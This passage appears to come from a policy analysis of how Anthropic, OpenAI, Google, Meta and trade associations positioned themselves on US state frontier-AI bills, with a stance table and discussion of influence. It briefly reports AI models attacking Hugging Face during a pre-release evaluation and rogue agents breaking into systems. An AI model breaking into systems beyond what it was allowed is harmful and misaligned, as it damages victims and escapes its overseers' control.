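| Anthropic | Own: qualified approval | Own: against | Own: endorsed | Own: supported | Own: supported |
| OpenAI | Own: opposed | Association: in favour | Own: sought alternative compliance and lobbied against the bill; supported the law in 2026 | Own: supported | Own: opposed, but supported the audits |
| Google | Own: opposed | Own: in favour | Association: opposed | Association: opposed | Own: opposed |
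| Meta | Own: opposed | Own: in favour | Association: opposed unless amended. Own, after signing: "positive step" | Association: opposed | Association: against audits in earlier drafts |
| Microsoft | Own: critical letter | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Amazon | Association: opposed | Association: in favour | Association: opposed | Association: opposed | Association: against audits in earlier drafts |
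| xAI | Musk personally: cautious support | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Amazon left public statements to its trade associations in every case, which may have been convenient because it was also one of Anthropic's largest investors. Google and Meta made their own statements on the 2024 proposals and the moratorium, but did so less often on the state bills that followed.

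### Whether OpenAI followed Anthropic

The order of events partly supports the idea that OpenAI followed Anthropic. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while OpenAI was lobbying against it, and claimed to be the first AI developer to support the Illinois bill. OpenAI ended up on Anthropic's side on both bills.

But on other points OpenAI was level with Anthropic or ahead of it. It asked for compulsory federal evaluations on 3 June 2026, the same month Anthropic published its own framework and seven weeks before Anthropic declared that transparency was no longer enough. OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to promptly notify an organisation if their models break into its protected systems. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, included a comparable duty to report such break-ins to the government. If either company copied the other, it may have been Anthropic, but both were more likely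 reacting to the same attacks.

OpenAI had also asked for regulation before Anthropic first broke with the trade associations. Altman asked Congress for AI oversight in 2023, so OpenAI's position in 2026 was partly a return to its earlier one.

Several other pressures can explain the change, though each fits some parts of it better than others.

Once SB 53 took effect in January 2026, OpenAI had to comply with it and had little to gain from opposing similar laws elsewhere. Matching state laws were also preferable to 50 different ones, and OpenAI itself wrote that common state rules could reduce fragmentation. These incentives best explain its support for the RAISE Act and most of the Illinois law. They don't explain why OpenAI accepted audits in Illinois or asked California to go further.

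In his 2025 letter, Lehane wrote that the European code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. OpenAI could therefore support such state laws without much extra work. But the code did not cause OpenAI's change of position, because the company was already preparing to sign it when it asked California to exempt signatories.

In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier developers told Politico this improvised, case-by-case approach was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. A company that cannot predict when the government will block its product has a strong reason to want written rules. The restrictions could have made OpenAI's September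 appeal to Congress more urgent, but OpenAI had testified for the Illinois bill before they were imposed. Lehane did not mention the restrictions in September, though a company in a regulated industry may not want to criticise the White House in public.

OpenAI's August request closely matches the Hugging Face attack. AI models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release, and OpenAI asked for monitoring during evaluations and notice to the victims. The Business Times also linked the September appeal to rogue agents. The attacks can't explain OpenAI's testimony in May, but they are the most convincing reason for its later demands.

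Lehane himself wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the California bills "in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen." OpenAI also had an interest in looking responsible, since it was preparing to go public and its own agents had caused some of the alarm. OpenAI would have had both motives without Anthropic's example.

No developer is confirmed to have cited Anthropic's position as a reason for its own on any of these bills. OpenAI's June agenda and September article do not mention Anthropic. Companies rarely credit their closest rivals, so the lack of credit is only weak evidence against influence. It also leaves open whether Anthropic influenced other companies' voluntary safety commitments.

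Officials had less reason to avoid mentioning Anthropic. Wiener credited it with some of the amendments to SB 1047 and praised its endorsement of SB 53. David Sacks, the White House adviser, blamed it for the spread of state AI bills. But the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026), which announced the vote for the evaluations, quoted three senators at the top, and none of them mentioned Anthropic. One of the three, Barry Finegold, who led the bill, emphasised the speed of AI development and the state's competitiveness.

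Anthropic may still have influenced OpenAI indirectly. When one large developer tells lawmakers that it can accept an audit, a competitor that calls audits unworkable has to explain why. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, helped the case for the Illinois requirements by telling NBC News that they reflected what leading companies already did, as SoylentNews reported. Anthropic also supported SB 53, which later gave OpenAI a reason to prefer uniform state rules. But Anthropic's endorsement probably had only a modest effect on whether SB 53 passed, so its influence on OpenAI through the bill would also be modest.

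Google's and Meta's conduct also suggests that developers did not generally follow Anthropic. Both saw the same endorsements as OpenAI, but neither is known to have supported a state frontier AI bill before it became law. They did join OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to hire outside auditors under the White House accord, but that agreement is voluntary.

### Whether the associations softened their positions

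It is unclear whether TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress became more willing to accept regulation. TechNet and CCIA asked for a veto of SB 1047 in 2024, then took the milder position of "oppose unless amended" on SB 53 a year later, but SB 53 was also a milder bill than SB 1047. When Illinois proposed more demanding rules in 2026, CCIA again opposed the whole bill and TechNet objected to the audits.

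TechNet offers the best test of Anthropic's influence because both Anthropic and OpenAI had joined it. Even after both companies supported the Illinois bill, TechNet's representative criticised the audits in committee. Either they had left TechNet by then, or their support was not enough to change its position. Its other members include companies that do not develop frontier models and may have worried more about later laws that would affect them.

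The Chamber of Progress took the most consistent position, opposing SB 1047, SB 53 and SB 315 outright, but its arguments changed. In April 2024 it warned that SB 1047 would "entrench the largest incumbent players" by treating models built on existing ones more favourably than entirely new ones (Chamber of Progress, 2024). By 2026 its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, was more worried about the large developers themselves, and called the Illinois rules "all liability and no standards."

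In 2026 the associations also said less about whether catastrophic risks existed. A 2024 joint letter, published by NetChoice and also signed by the Chamber of Progress, had quoted academic research that models such as ChatGPT "pose no existential threat to humanity". In 2026 the associations mainly argued that auditors were not ready and that states should not act separately. These objections are easier to answer, because governments can write standards and train auditors. But none of the three associations is known to have promised to support mandatory audits once governments have done so.
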